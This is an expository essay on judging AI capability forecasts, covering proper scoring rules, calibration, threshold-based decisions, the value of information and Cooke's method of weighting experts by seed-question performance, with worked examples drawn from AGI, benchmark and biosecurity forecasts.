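# When AI capability forecasts help a decision-maker, given that nobody knows the true probabilities

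## Capability forecasts, scores and decisions

A capability forecast is a probability, or a spread of probabilities, for what AI systems will be able to do by a given date. Academics, forecasting platforms and AI companies produce these forecasts, mostly for people who have to make decisions about AI before anyone knows how capable it will become. A weather forecaster can look back on thousands of similar days, but an AI system does a given thing for the first time only once. Even after it happens, nobody knows whether the chance of its happening by that date was 20% or 60%. Since decision-makers can't compare the forecast with the true probability, they need another reason to rely on it or ignore it.

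### Three forecasts

The simplest kind names a test and a date. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed a survey in which 421 people forecast what AI would achieve during 2025. One question concerned FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. The best score stood at 2% at the time of the forecasts, or 24% after OpenAI announced its o3 model. The median forecast for the end of the year was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. (The 40% here is a test score. A full forecast would spread probability over all the scores that might come out.)

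Forecasts of the year a capability will arrive need more careful reading. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a panel's forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI). The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. Assuming they do, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

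The 2050 figure assumes that AGI comes this century, so it doesn't mean that experts expect AGI by 2050. Multiplying the two answers gives a chance of about 40% by 2050 and about 60% by 2065, so the chance reaches 50% somewhere between those dates. These figures are rough, because multiplying the medians of two separate questions need not give the experts' median forecast for a given year.

A conditional forecast is a forecast of what will happen if some event occurs or somebody takes some action. METR (2025), an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, ran a pilot with 8 specialists in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters, meaning generalists with high accuracy in earlier forecasting contests. Participants estimated the probability that AI would progress as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. METR measured progress in "effective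 compute", meaning how many times more computing power the older methods would have needed to match the newer model. The specialists' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. METR then asked both groups to suppose that AI had outdone human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects. The specialists' median rose only to 20.5%, while the superforecasters' rose to 18%. With 18 participants, the pilot suggests but doesn't establish that observing this AI performance would bring the two groups' forecasts close together.

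### Who has to decide

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a safety policy with a threshold for when AI-assisted research doubles the pace of AI progress. On 10 November 2026 it declared the threshold met. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the company based this on a forecast, using its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress rather than what it had observed in current models. A laboratory in this position has to choose whether to tighten its safeguards before any model has shown the ability in question. One option, which UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* describes, is to rewrite the policy so that humans keep control over the development of the most advanced models.

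The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice for companies with the most advanced models, requires each signatory to define tiers of risk and describe the safeguards it would need at each tier. The company must also forecast when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached so far. It may give the forecast as a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must state the assumptions behind it.

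A regulator might have to decide whether to make companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their customers and orders. For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology for the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median answer was 0.3%. It rose to 1.25% when the experts supposed that AI had enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza, and fell back to 0.4% when they also supposed that the law required screening and that AI companies had protected their models against jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's safeguards). The regulator needs a capability forecast as well as these forecasts of harm, because the 1.25% matters only to the extent that AI is likely to give non-experts that kind of help.

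A funder deciding whether to pay for yearly assessments of AI or continuous monitoring needs some view of when transformative capabilities might emerge. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, argue that yearly assessments will be too slow if these capabilities emerge in the late 2020s. If they are decades off, yearly assessments may be enough.

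These decisions have roughly the same structure, which we can describe with five variables. The prior, p, is the probability the decision-maker assigns to an event before hearing any forecast. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) gives the example of a disease that 0.1% of people have. Someone who knows nothing else puts his own chance of having it at 0.1%. He raises this to about 1% if he tests positive on a test that is ten times more likely to come up positive in the sick than in the healthy. The forecast is q, and the outcome, y, is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. We call these threshold decisions because the choice changes when the decision-maker's belief crosses some level, t. For example, a laboratory might introduce a costly safeguard only if it thinks a capability is more than 10% likely. The last variable, r, is the true probability, which is awkward to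 use because nobody knows it.

### What "true probability" could mean

The true distribution is the set of probabilities that a perfectly informed forecaster would state. This idea is clear for a roulette wheel, since anyone can spin it ten thousand times and count the results, but people disagree about what facts there are for such a forecaster to know when an event happens only once.

On one interpretation, r is an objective chance that doesn't depend on what anyone believes, like the chance that a radioactive atom decays within the hour. Perhaps AI progress has chances of this kind. But much of what decides next year's test scores may already be settled by the chips that companies have ordered or the training runs they have half finished. The objective chance could then be close to 0 or 1 while every sensible outsider says 40%.

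On a more modest reading, r is the best probability that the available evidence allows, so it depends on whose evidence is meant. An engineer who has seen unpublished results and a civil servant who reads the news would have different values of r for the same event on the same day, without either being mistaken.

One could also hold that there is no true probability, only the outcome y, which records whether the event happened. Neyman's mathematics is compatible with this view. When he works out how much a forecaster expects to lose by stating a distribution other than the true one, he puts "true" in quotation marks and adds that the true distribution can be taken to be the one with 100% on whatever actually happens.

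Whichever reading is right, forecasters do not know r when they make a forecast. Sarma and colleagues point out that experts have no track record on AGI because it has not yet arrived. People with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often come to very different conclusions. Framing a question differently, without changing the definition, can shift estimated arrival dates by ten to fifteen years. METR's specialists and superforecasters gave median probabilities of 20% and 8% for the same event, so if r exists for that event, at least one of the medians was wrong. The second International AI Safety Report, as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026), describes the way models acquire new capabilities as "often difficult to predict, even for developers".

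### Scoring one forecast

Nobody can measure the distance from q to r, so forecasters measure the distance from q to y. A scoring rule is a formula for doing this, and an obvious formula can reward forecasters for exaggerating. Suppose a forecaster earns points equal to the probability she gave to whatever happened, and she believes an event is 60% likely. If she reports 0.6, she expects 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 points. If she reports 1, she expects 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.60 points.

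A proper scoring rule is one under which a forecaster expects the best grade by stating what he or she believes. The best-known is the Brier score, the squared gap between forecast and outcome, (q − y)², where lower is better. The same forecaster now expects a penalty of 0.24 if she reports 0.6 and 0.40 if she claims certainty. The algebra is short. Someone who believes b and reports q expects a penalty of

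b(1 − q)² + (1 − b)q² = (q − b)² + b(1 − b),

and the right-hand side is smallest when q equals b.

The log score is the other common proper scoring rule. It is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, which is ln q if the event occurs and ln(1 − q) if it does not. Higher scores are better, and a perfect score is zero.

The survey that Epoch AI analysed supplies a real case. It asked whether OpenAI would raise the cybersecurity risk level of its models from low to medium, on the company's own scale. The median forecast was 60%, and OpenAI did raise it. Set beside that an imaginary forecaster who had said 20%:

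| Forecast | Brier score, event happens | Log score, event happens | Brier score, event does not happen | Log score, event does not happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 | ln 0.2 = −1.61 | 0.04 | −0.22 |
| 0.6 | (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 | ln 0.6 = −0.51 | 0.36 | −0.92 |

The 0.6 forecast scored better on both rules because the event happened. That isn't enough to make it the better forecast, because the true probability could still have been 20%, and events with that probability happen one time in five.

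The Brier and log scores differ most on rare events. If one forecaster gives an epidemic a 0.3% chance, another gives it 1.5%, and the epidemic occurs, their Brier scores are nearly equal, at 0.994 and 0.970, but their log scores are −5.8 and −4.2. A forecaster who had said zero would get a log score of minus infinity. Neyman recommends the log score when it is important to distinguish very low probabilities from extremely low ones.

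Published Brier scores use more than one scale. The original version adds the squared gaps for "yes" and "no", which doubles every figure in the table. Neyman also makes the doubled score negative, so that higher is better. The 0.16 above would be 0.32 on the original scale and −0.32 on Neyman's.

### Calibration and informativeness

Many forecasts together can be judged on calibration and informativeness as well as on their average penalty. A forecaster is well calibrated if events to which he gives probability x happen a fraction x of the time, so that about 80% of the things he calls 80% likely come true. Informativeness is how far his forecasts separate the events that happen from the events that do not. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo 2019) compares someone who makes every prediction with 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time with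 someone who is 93% confident and right 93% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but on the table's scale their Brier scores are 0.16 and about 0.07, a difference that comes entirely from informativeness.

An invented case takes this to its limit. Ada, Ben and Cleo each forecast the same hundred events, of which forty happen.

Ada gives a 40% chance to each of a hundred events, and 40 of them happen. Her calibration is therefore perfect, and her average Brier score is 0.24. But 40% is just the base rate, the share of such events that happen. A listener who knows the base rate already holds p = 0.4, so hearing q = 0.4 from Ada never changes their estimate. A listener who doesn't know it learns it from her first forecast and learns nothing from the other 99.

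Ben sorts the events into two groups of fifty. He says 70% for one group, in which thirty-five happen, and 10% for the other, in which five happen. His calibration is as good as Ada's, and his Brier score is 0.15. Cleo sorts the events the same way but says 90% and 30%, so her forecasts are all twenty points too high. Her Brier score is 0.19, which is still better than Ada's. A listener who has seen Cleo's record can subtract twenty points from each of her forecasts to get Ben's.

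Ada's habit amounts to a baseline, a simple rule that people compare forecasts against. Other common baselines are "no change" and "the trend continues". Baselines can be hard to beat. Neyman notes that weather models running on some of the world's fastest computers do worse than plain historical averages when forecasting more than ten days ahead. But on FrontierMath, a forecast of "no change" from the 24% that followed o3 would have missed the final score by almost 17 points, while the median forecaster missed it by less than one.

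A forecast can beat every baseline and still not change what a decision-maker does. The laboratory that acts above 10% does the same thing at 20% as at 60%. Cleo's forecasts are poorly calibrated, but they could be quite useful to someone who knows how to correct them. People who study forecasting disagree about what must be true of a forecast for it to help a decision-maker. Some favor whatever improves on the decision-maker's own belief, while others favor experts who scored well on questions with known answers, the pooled opinion of many forecasters, or the trend in measured results. Some would not base a plan on any single probability.

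## The view that a forecast is worth what it adds to the decision-maker's own belief

On this view, a forecast helps a decision-maker if she makes better choices after hearing it than she would have without it. Even a mediocre forecast can be valuable to someone who knew nothing, and a very accurate one is useless if she already believed the same thing. We therefore compare her prior, p, with her belief after hearing the forecast. For now, we assume that she adopts the forecast, q, as her belief.

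Suppose a laboratory can buy a safeguard against a dangerous capability that may appear in its models this year. The safeguard costs $20 million. It will prevent $100 million of damage if the capability appears and nothing otherwise. If we count the damage as 1, the safeguard costs 0.2, and this is the threshold t. Buying it pays 1 − t if the capability appears and −t if it doesn't, so with a true probability of r it pays on average

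r(1 − t) − (1 − r)t = r − t.

The laboratory gets 0 if it doesn't buy, so it should buy if it thinks the capability is more than 20% likely. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) traces this way of counting costs to a 1922 article on weather warnings. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) applies the same method to a system that can send a doubtful answer to a human reviewer. If the answer is 30% likely to be faulty, a review is worth having when it costs 20% of the damage a faulty answer would do, but not when it costs 40%.

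A forecast on the same side of the threshold t as the laboratory's prior does not change its decision. If the forecast raises the laboratory's belief above t, the laboratory buys the safeguard and gains r − t. If the forecast lowers the belief below t, the laboratory does not buy the safeguard and gains t − r. Either gain is negative if r and the forecast are on opposite sides of t.

### Averaging over thresholds

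Someone who publishes forecasts rarely knows the thresholds of the people who will use them. One way round this is to imagine a crowd of decision-makers with thresholds at every level from 0 to 1, equally common at each, and to average the gain over the whole crowd. When q is above p, only people with thresholds between the two change their decision, so the average gain is

∫ (r − t) dt from p to q = r(q − p) − (q² − p²)/2 = ½[(r − p)² − (r − q)²].

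The final expression is the same when q is below p. It is half the amount by which the forecast reduces the squared distance to the true probability. If the laboratory's prior is 5%, the forecast is 22% and the truth is 15%, the average gain is half of 0.0100 − 0.0049, or 0.00255. If each decision-maker has $100 million at stake, the average gain is $255,000.

This squared distance is the one in the Brier score, which we can also derive by starting from the outcome. Suppose a forecaster says 60% and the event doesn't happen. Everyone with a threshold below 0.6 has acted needlessly and lost t. Those losses add up to 0.18, half the Brier penalty of 0.36. If the event does happen, everyone with a threshold above 0.6 has failed to act and lost 1 − t. Those losses add up to 0.08, again half the penalty. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) gives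 this derivation with the losses doubled, so they add up to the Brier score. *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) keeps the half. Flores and colleagues omit the half from their version of the theorem, which changes the size of the figures but not the ranking of any two forecasters.

So the Brier score is a total of the losses that people would suffer by acting on the forecast.

### Savage's curve

Giving every threshold the same weight is itself a judgement. *One Curve, Different Weights* (2026) points out that equal weighting makes a 90% threshold count as much as a 5% threshold, even for a decision-maker who uses only one of them.

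To weight thresholds differently, let w(t) be the weight on threshold t, and draw a curve G whose second derivative is w(t), so that it bends most sharply where the weight is greatest. The weighted gain from moving from p to q is then

∫ (r − t) w(t) dt from p to q = D(r, p) − D(r, q),

where D(r, q) = G(r) − G(q) − (r − q)G′(q).

Mathematicians call D a Bregman divergence. D(r, q) is the height of the curve at r above the tangent drawn at q. It is zero when q equals r and positive otherwise, so it behaves like a distance from the truth. With a constant weight of 2, the curve is G(x) = x² and D is the squared distance (r − q)².

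The statistician Leonard Savage showed in 1971 that, apart from technical exceptions, every proper scoring rule comes from a convex curve of this kind. Hendrickson and Buehler (1971), in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters*, used convex analysis to generalise an earlier characterisation by McCarthy. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, describe Savage's result geometrically. A forecast's score is the height, at the outcome, of the line tangent to the curve at the forecast. For G(x) = x² and a forecast of 0.6, the tangent has a height of 0.84 at 1 and −0.36 at 0. These scores are 1 minus the Brier penalty of 0.16, and 0 minus the Brier penalty of 0.36.

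The picture also shows why a forecaster does best by reporting her true belief under every rule of this kind, as under the Brier score. If she believes b and reports r, her expected score is the height at b of the tangent drawn at r. A convex curve never falls below its tangents, so she does best with the tangent that touches the curve at b, which she gets by reporting b.

Savage's curve does not show where the weights come from. Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, connected them to decisions, using a method that covers all proper scoring rules and all simple choices between two actions. As Che, Li and Luo (2026) explain in *Learning Against Nature*, on his reading a decision-maker does not know which choices she will face, and the bend of the curve at each point represents how many of them she expects to have a threshold there. Conversely, Parry,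 Dawid and Lauritzen (2012) show in *Proper Local Scoring Rules* that almost any decision problem yields a proper scoring rule if we grade each forecast by the loss from the action it would lead someone to take. In *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, the philosopher Benjamin Levinstein concludes that, for a single person under natural assumptions, the practical loss she should expect from holding a given degree of belief is itself a proper scoring rule.

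The log score comes from the weight 1/(t(1 − t)), which is about 25 times greater at a threshold of 1% than at 50%. The expected improvement in log score from p to q is

r ln(q/p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)),

or about 0.055 for the laboratory that moves from 5% to 22% when the truth is 15%.

Tammet and colleagues also interpret the log score in terms of a gambler's wealth. The gambler bets at even odds and divides all her money between the two outcomes in proportion to the forecast. With $100 and a forecast of 80%, she ends up with $160 if the event happens and $40 if it doesn't. Over many bets, her wealth grows fastest if the forecasts equal the true probabilities. In one of their simulations, a gambler who combined two sources by the wrong formula had 54% of a perfectly informed gambler's wealth after ten rounds and about 1/478 after a hundred. They then calculated the same shortfall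 from threshold decisions, weighting each threshold t by 1/(t(1 − t)), and the two figures agreed to four decimal places.

Different weights on the thresholds can change which of two forecasts counts as closer to the truth. If the true probability is 1%, moving the forecast from 1.9% to 0.15% slightly improves the expected Brier score but worsens the expected log score, because the log score puts so much weight on thresholds of a fraction of a percent. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) reports that the two scores also rank two real forecasting systems, ASSA and MCSTAT, in opposite orders.

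A decision-maker who roughly knows her threshold can score forecasts over only the thresholds she might use. Flores and colleagues developed a way to do this in response to medical statisticians' complaint that the Brier score averages over thresholds no doctor would use. Their method moves any forecast outside the range of plausible thresholds to the nearest end of that range before scoring it. They tried it on models that predict breast cancer. Experts disagree about whether the threshold for recommending the preventive drug tamoxifen should be a risk of 1.66%, 2% or 3%. One model, which Flores and colleagues had tuned to a 2% threshold, had the worst ordinary Brier score (0.0415, against 0.0263 for each of the others) but the smallest losses over thresholds from 1.66% to 3%.

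### Scoring without the true probability

All these gains depend on r, which nobody knows. The difference between two Brier scores nevertheless estimates the gain without it. If the true probability is r, the algebra that showed the Brier score to be proper gives an expected penalty on the prior of

E[(p − y)²] = (r − p)² + r(1 − r).

The second term is the variance of the outcome, the part of the penalty that even a perfectly informed forecaster would suffer. The expected penalty on the forecast contains exactly the same term. Subtracting one penalty from the other removes it:

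E[(p − y)² − (q − y)²] = (r − p)² − (r − q)².

People can observe everything on the left-hand side. For the laboratory with a prior of 5% and a forecast of 22%, the score difference favours the forecast by 0.2941 if the capability appears and the prior by 0.0459 if it doesn't. With a true probability of 15%, the average difference is 0.15 × 0.2941 − 0.85 × 0.0459 = 0.0051 in the forecast's favour, the same figure we got from r directly. No single question yields a difference of 0.0051, and it may take a great many questions for the average to settle near it.

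Lai, Gross and Shen (2011) prove in *Evaluating probability forecasts* that, under mild conditions, the average observed difference approaches the average true difference as questions accumulate. Their proof allows later forecasts to depend on earlier results, as real forecasts do. Replacing r with the outcome works because the difference between the two penalties is linear in r and the outcome equals r on average. Parry and colleagues note the same linearity for proper scoring rules in general. Absolute error lacks this linearity, and Lai and colleagues show that outcomes cannot be used this way to rank two forecasts by |r − q|. Scoring by |y − q| amounts to using the formula described earlier that rewards exaggeration.

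The identity requires r to take account of everything that p and q are based on. A civil servant's best estimate from the newspapers can't serve as r for an engineer's forecast that draws on unpublished results, because the outcome no longer averages out to the civil servant's estimate once the engineer's forecast is known. If we take the view that there is no true probability, only an outcome, we can replace r with y and the identity still holds.

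### When a closer forecast does harm

A forecast can be closer to the truth than the decision-maker's own belief and still lead to a worse decision. The laboratory's prior of 5% is ten points below the true probability of 15%, while the forecast of 22% is only seven points above it. But the safeguard is worth buying only if the probability is above 20%. The laboratory would have correctly decided against buying it based on the prior, but after hearing the more accurate forecast, it buys the safeguard and loses 0.05 on average, or $5 million.

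The averages don't show who gains and who loses from the forecast. People with thresholds between 5% and 15% gain a total of 0.005, and people with thresholds between 15% and 22% lose a total of 0.00245, which leaves the net gain of 0.00255 we found before. Someone whose threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 10% and 30% loses 0.006 on average.

A forecast q is safe for everyone, whatever their threshold, exactly when q lies between p and r, inclusive. Suppose q is above p. The forecast then changes a person's choice only if her threshold t is between p and q, and she gains r − t. If q is no higher than r, all of those thresholds are below r, so nobody loses. If q is higher than r, anyone with a threshold below q but above both p and r will act when she shouldn't, and loses t − r. The same argument applies in reverse to a forecast below p.

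A forecast that moves people toward the truth without passing it therefore cannot do harm on average, however small the move. One that overshoots harms some people, even if it leaves them much closer to the truth than they were. Suppose a laboratory shares the superforecasters' median of 8% for very rapid AI progress in METR's pilot, then adopts the specialists' 20%. If the true probability is 12%, the change helps the laboratory if its threshold is 10% and hurts it if its threshold is 15%. If the true probability is 25%, the change does not hurt the laboratory at either threshold.

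### Moving part of the way

The danger of overshooting suggests an obvious precaution, which is to move only part of the way towards the forecast. A decision-maker who moves a share s of the way ends up at p + s(q − p). The laboratory that moves halfway from 5% to 22% arrives at 13.5%, which is below the true 15%, so the move can't hurt it at any threshold:

| Threshold | Choice at 5% | Choice at 22% | Gain from moving to 22% | Choice at 13.5% | Gain from moving to 13.5% |
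|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | buy | buy | 0 | buy | 0 |
| 10% | don't buy | buy | +0.05 | buy | +0.05 |
| 14% | don't buy | buy | +0.01 | don't buy | 0 |
| 20% | don't buy | buy | −0.05 | don't buy | 0 |
| 30% | don't buy | don't buy | 0 | don't buy | 0 |

Moving only halfway to the forecast misses a gain at a threshold of 14%. Averaged over all thresholds, though, it gains about 0.0049, almost twice what full adoption gains, and moving to exactly 15% would gain only slightly more, 0.005. The furthest the decision-maker can move towards the forecast without making the decision worse at any threshold is a share of (r − p)/(q − p), here about 59% of the way.

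Nobody can calculate that share for a single question, since it contains r. Over a set of resolved questions, though, a decision-maker can find the share that would have given her the lowest total Brier penalty. It is the slope from a regression, without a constant, of y − p on q − p:

s = Σ(q − p)(y − p) / Σ(q − p)².

As before, the outcome can stand in for the true probability because the formula is linear in y. But the decision-maker has to write down her own probability before she hears each forecast, or she will have no p to put in the formula.

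For a listener who starts every question at the base rate of 40%, the regression gives a slope of 0.69 for Cleo, the imaginary forecaster whose probabilities are all twenty points too high. Moving 69% of the way towards Cleo's forecasts gives the listener a Brier score of 0.178, compared with 0.19 for adopting them outright and 0.24 for ignoring them. But when Cleo says 90%, the listener now believes 75%, which is still above the correct 70%, because the share that is best on average can be too large for some questions and too small for others. If the listener adds a constant to the regression, the slope becomes 1 and the constant is −0.2, which corrects Cleo's twenty-point error on every question.

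Lai and colleagues describe a related regression that the statistician David Cox proposed in 1958. It replaces each probability r with its log-odds, the logarithm of r/(1 − r), and compares the true log-odds with the forecaster's. A constant of 0 and a slope of 1 would mean perfect prediction.

The best share can also be greater than 1. Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, give the example of a forecaster whose 40% forecasts are followed by rain 20% of the time and whose 60% forecasts are followed by rain 80% of the time. A listener who starts at 50% should move three times as far as this forecaster suggests.

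Mixing probabilities linearly suits the Brier score. Neyman and Roughgarden show that mixing log-odds suits the log score. Moving the laboratory halfway from 5% to 22% would then give about 10.9%, instead of the 13.5% from linear mixing. If we treat the prior and the forecast as two experts, the decision-maker can also use their results to learn the weights, by shifting a little weight after each outcome towards whatever would have scored better. With the Brier score and other bounded scoring rules, her total shortfall against the best fixed weights grows only with the square root of the number of questions, so the shortfall per question shrinks towards zero.

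All of this assumes that the resolved questions resemble the new one. A laboratory may not be able to judge from a forecaster's record on next year's test scores how much weight to give her forecast of AGI. Che and colleagues argue for moving partway toward a forecast even without a track record. Their decision-maker starts at 50% and receives one piece of evidence, which could be anything from pure noise to perfectly reliable. She wants to minimize her largest possible regret, where regret is the squared distance between her new belief and what she would believe if she knew how good the evidence was. Moving to 100% risks large regret if the evidence is noise, and staying at 50% risks the same if it is perfect, so her best choice is 75%, halfway between them. Real decision-makers usually know a bit more about a forecaster than this one does, so the result supports caution in general more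 than it supports the figure of 75%.

### The value a decision-maker expects

Anyone thinking of commissioning a forecast has to judge its value before she hears it, and she can do this using her own beliefs. Suppose the laboratory, still at 5%, could pay an outside evaluator to test its models. It thinks there is a 10% chance that the results will raise its belief to 41% and a 90% chance that they will lower it to 1%. These must average out at 5%, because if the laboratory expected the tests to raise its belief on average, it should have a higher belief already. At 41% it would buy the safeguard and expect to gain 0.41 − 0.20 = 0.21. At 1% it would do nothing, as it would without the tests. The tests are therefore worth 0.1 × 0.21 = 0.021, or $2.1 million, which is the most the laboratory should pay for them.

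This figure, the expected value of information, can be zero but never negative. The laboratory can still make the choice it would have made without the new evidence, so its best choice given that evidence is, by its own reckoning, at least as good. In 1951 David Blackwell compared sources of information by their value to decision-makers, and the statistician I. J. Good later used the argument to make a general case for looking at free evidence before acting.

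The same reasoning applies to news that has already arrived. A forecast that changes a belief a lot need not be worth more than one that changes it slightly. Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, call a measure of information valid if it equals the value of news in some decision problem. For a threshold decision, they show that news is worth the distance from the new belief to the threshold if the belief has crossed it, and nothing otherwise. With a threshold of 50%, a move from 49% to 90% is worth 0.4, while a move from 51% to 90% is worth nothing. They also prove that no distance measure in the strict mathematical sense is valid, including the size of the change in belief.

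Each of these measures of information is paired with a measure of uncertainty. For the Brier score, uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is 0.0475 for the laboratory before the tests and 0.0331 on average afterwards. The difference of 0.0144 equals the average squared change in its belief. The tests reduce uncertainty only on average, and a particular result can increase it. The alarming result, which is the one that makes the tests worth buying, raises the laboratory's belief to 41% and its uncertainty to 0.242, about five times what it was.

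The forecast of 22% cost the laboratory money, although Frankel and Kamenica's measure valued it at 0.02, the distance from 22% to the threshold of 20%. Their measure uses the new belief to value a change of mind, so the value is never negative. Using the true probability of 15% instead, the same forecast was worth −0.05.

Part of the gap is bad luck. In Neyman's example of the rare disease, someone who would take an unpleasant treatment at any risk above 0.5% takes it after a positive test, but about 99 times in 100 he is healthy. The test is still worth having if the treatment sufficiently benefits the one person in 100 who is sick.

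The other part is more serious, because it does not average out. The guarantee applies to a decision-maker who draws the right conclusion from what she hears. On hearing "22%", the laboratory should have adopted the probability that such events really have when this forecaster says 22% and the laboratory's own prior is 5%. Instead it took the forecast at face value, as though the forecaster were perfectly informed. A decision-maker who trusts forecasters too much can lose money year after year while expecting each new forecast to help her. The regression in the previous section checks for this, because it compares her changes of mind with what happened rather than with her later opinion.

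### Forecasts that cross no threshold

The view that a forecast helps only by changing a decision seems too harsh, because it implies that a forecast is worth nothing if it doesn't move the decision-maker's belief across a threshold. If the forecaster had told the laboratory 15%, she would have been exactly right, but the laboratory would still have kept its money, as it was going to do at 5%.

For one decision with a known threshold, a difference between forecasts matters only if it changes the decision. In Hu and Wu's example, rain forecasts are wrong by twenty percentage points every day. Someone who carries an umbrella whenever rain is at least 50% likely loses nothing by the errors, because she leaves it at home at both 20% and 40% and takes it at both 60% and 80%. In simulations by Tammet and colleagues, four formulas for combining two reports led to the same losses, to four decimal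 places, when a review cost half the damage it prevented. When it cost a fifth, simple averaging led to losses of 0.182 a round, compared with a possible minimum of 0.165.

Decision-makers seldom know their thresholds that well. The laboratory based its 20% threshold on an estimate of the damage the safeguard would prevent. If that damage is really $200 million, the threshold is 10%, and the move from 5% to 15% crosses it. A laboratory that thinks its threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 10% to 30% should place some value on a forecast of 15%. The doctors who disagree about tamoxifen are in a similar position, although they disagree about the right threshold, not the patient's risk.

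A regulator, a funder and a laboratory may all read the same forecast but act at different probabilities, so an error that is harmless to one may hurt another. For example, somebody who carries an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is at least 30% will carry one when Hu and Wu's forecaster says 40%, even though the true chance is only 20%. To protect every possible user, Hu and Wu measure how much a decision-maker could gain from having the forecasts recalibrated, in the decision where the errors do the most harm. If payoffs range from 0 to 1, this gain is at most twice the average calibration error.

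Even with one user and a fixed threshold, a forecast that changes no decision today may matter once more evidence arrives. Frankel and Kamenica note that their measure values each piece of news in isolation. Suppose two independent pieces of evidence would each raise the laboratory's belief from 5% to 15%. Neither alone would justify the safeguard, but together they raise the belief to 37%, since each multiplies the odds by about 3.4, and the laboratory should buy the safeguard. The first piece was therefore worth having even though it didn't justify the purchase when it arrived. A small change of belief can also matter when a decision has more than two options, because it may justify a slightly larger budget.

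These replies don't show that every forecast is valuable. A laboratory that is already 90% sure of the danger, and certain that its threshold for buying the safeguard is near 20%, would buy it whether a forecast moved its belief to 70% or to 99%. The laboratory has no reason to pay for a forecast unless the forecast, alone or with later evidence, might lower its belief below about 20%.

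## The view that experts should be scored first and weighted by their scores

A decision-maker can learn how far to move towards one forecaster once enough questions have resolved. Often, though, she faces several experts who disagree, and she has no record of how any of them did on questions like hers. In 1988 the mathematician Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed creating a record by testing the experts on questions with checkable answers, then giving more weight to those who did well. Analysts have used this method, called the classical model, with more than a hundred expert panels, on subjects from volcanoes to investment banking.

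People who use the model treat expert judgement as scientific data, which needs checking before anyone relies on it. Reputation is a poor substitute for that check. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, cite a review of six panels whose members ranked one another. The rankings matched the experts' experience and publication records, but not their performance.

### From seed questions to an accuracy score

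The test consists of seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know but the experts don't. Colson and Cooke describe a panel on the damage from foreign species that ships had carried into the Great Lakes. Nine experts answered thirteen seed questions about 2006, such as how many pounds of fish commercial boats had landed, and US agencies later published the true figures. The experts also answered 41 target questions, the ones the researchers cared about. Many of these were about what the lakes would have been like without those species, which nobody can look up.

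For each question, an expert states three numbers, called quantiles. She thinks the true answer has a 5% chance of being below the lowest, a 50% chance of being below the middle one and a 95% chance of being below the highest. The three numbers divide the possible answers into four bins. If her percentages are right, true answers fall into the bins with probabilities π = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05).

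The match is never perfect, so the analyst calculates how likely a mismatch at least that large would be if the expert's percentages were right. With ten questions, about one true answer should fall outside the range between her lowest and highest numbers. Colson and Cooke calculate that a well-calibrated expert would have three or more outside it 7% of the time, and five or more 0.2% of the time.

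The accuracy score applies this idea to all four bins. Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, gives the formula. If sₖ is the share of N answers that fall in bin k, the mismatch is

T = 2N Σ sₖ ln(sₖ/πₖ),

where an empty bin adds nothing. The score, C, is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a mismatch at least this large. When N is large, T follows a standard statistical curve, the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, so the analyst can read C off that curve.

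Suppose Dan and Eva each answer ten seed questions about how AI systems will score on various tests next month. For Dan, the four bins contain 1, 4, 5 and 0 of the true answers. His mismatch is 20 × (0.1 ln 2 + 0.4 ln 0.889 + 0.5 ln 1.111) = 1.50, which gives an accuracy score of 0.68. For Eva, the bins contain 3, 2, 2 and 3. Six of the ten true answers fall outside her ranges, when only about one should. Her mismatch is 15.0, which gives a score of about 0.002.

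Real experts are more often like Eva. Colson and Cooke looked at about 320 experts on 33 panels, and only 87 scored above 0.05. About a third scored below 0.0001.

In *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, Cooke (2022) uses an example to explain why he scores all of an expert's answers together instead of averaging a Brier score over the questions. An expert gives a 50% chance of heads on each of a hundred coin tosses. Her Brier score on each toss is the same whether it lands heads or tails, so her average is the same after a hundred heads as after fifty. If all hundred tosses landed heads, a test of the whole set would show that something was wrong with her probabilities.

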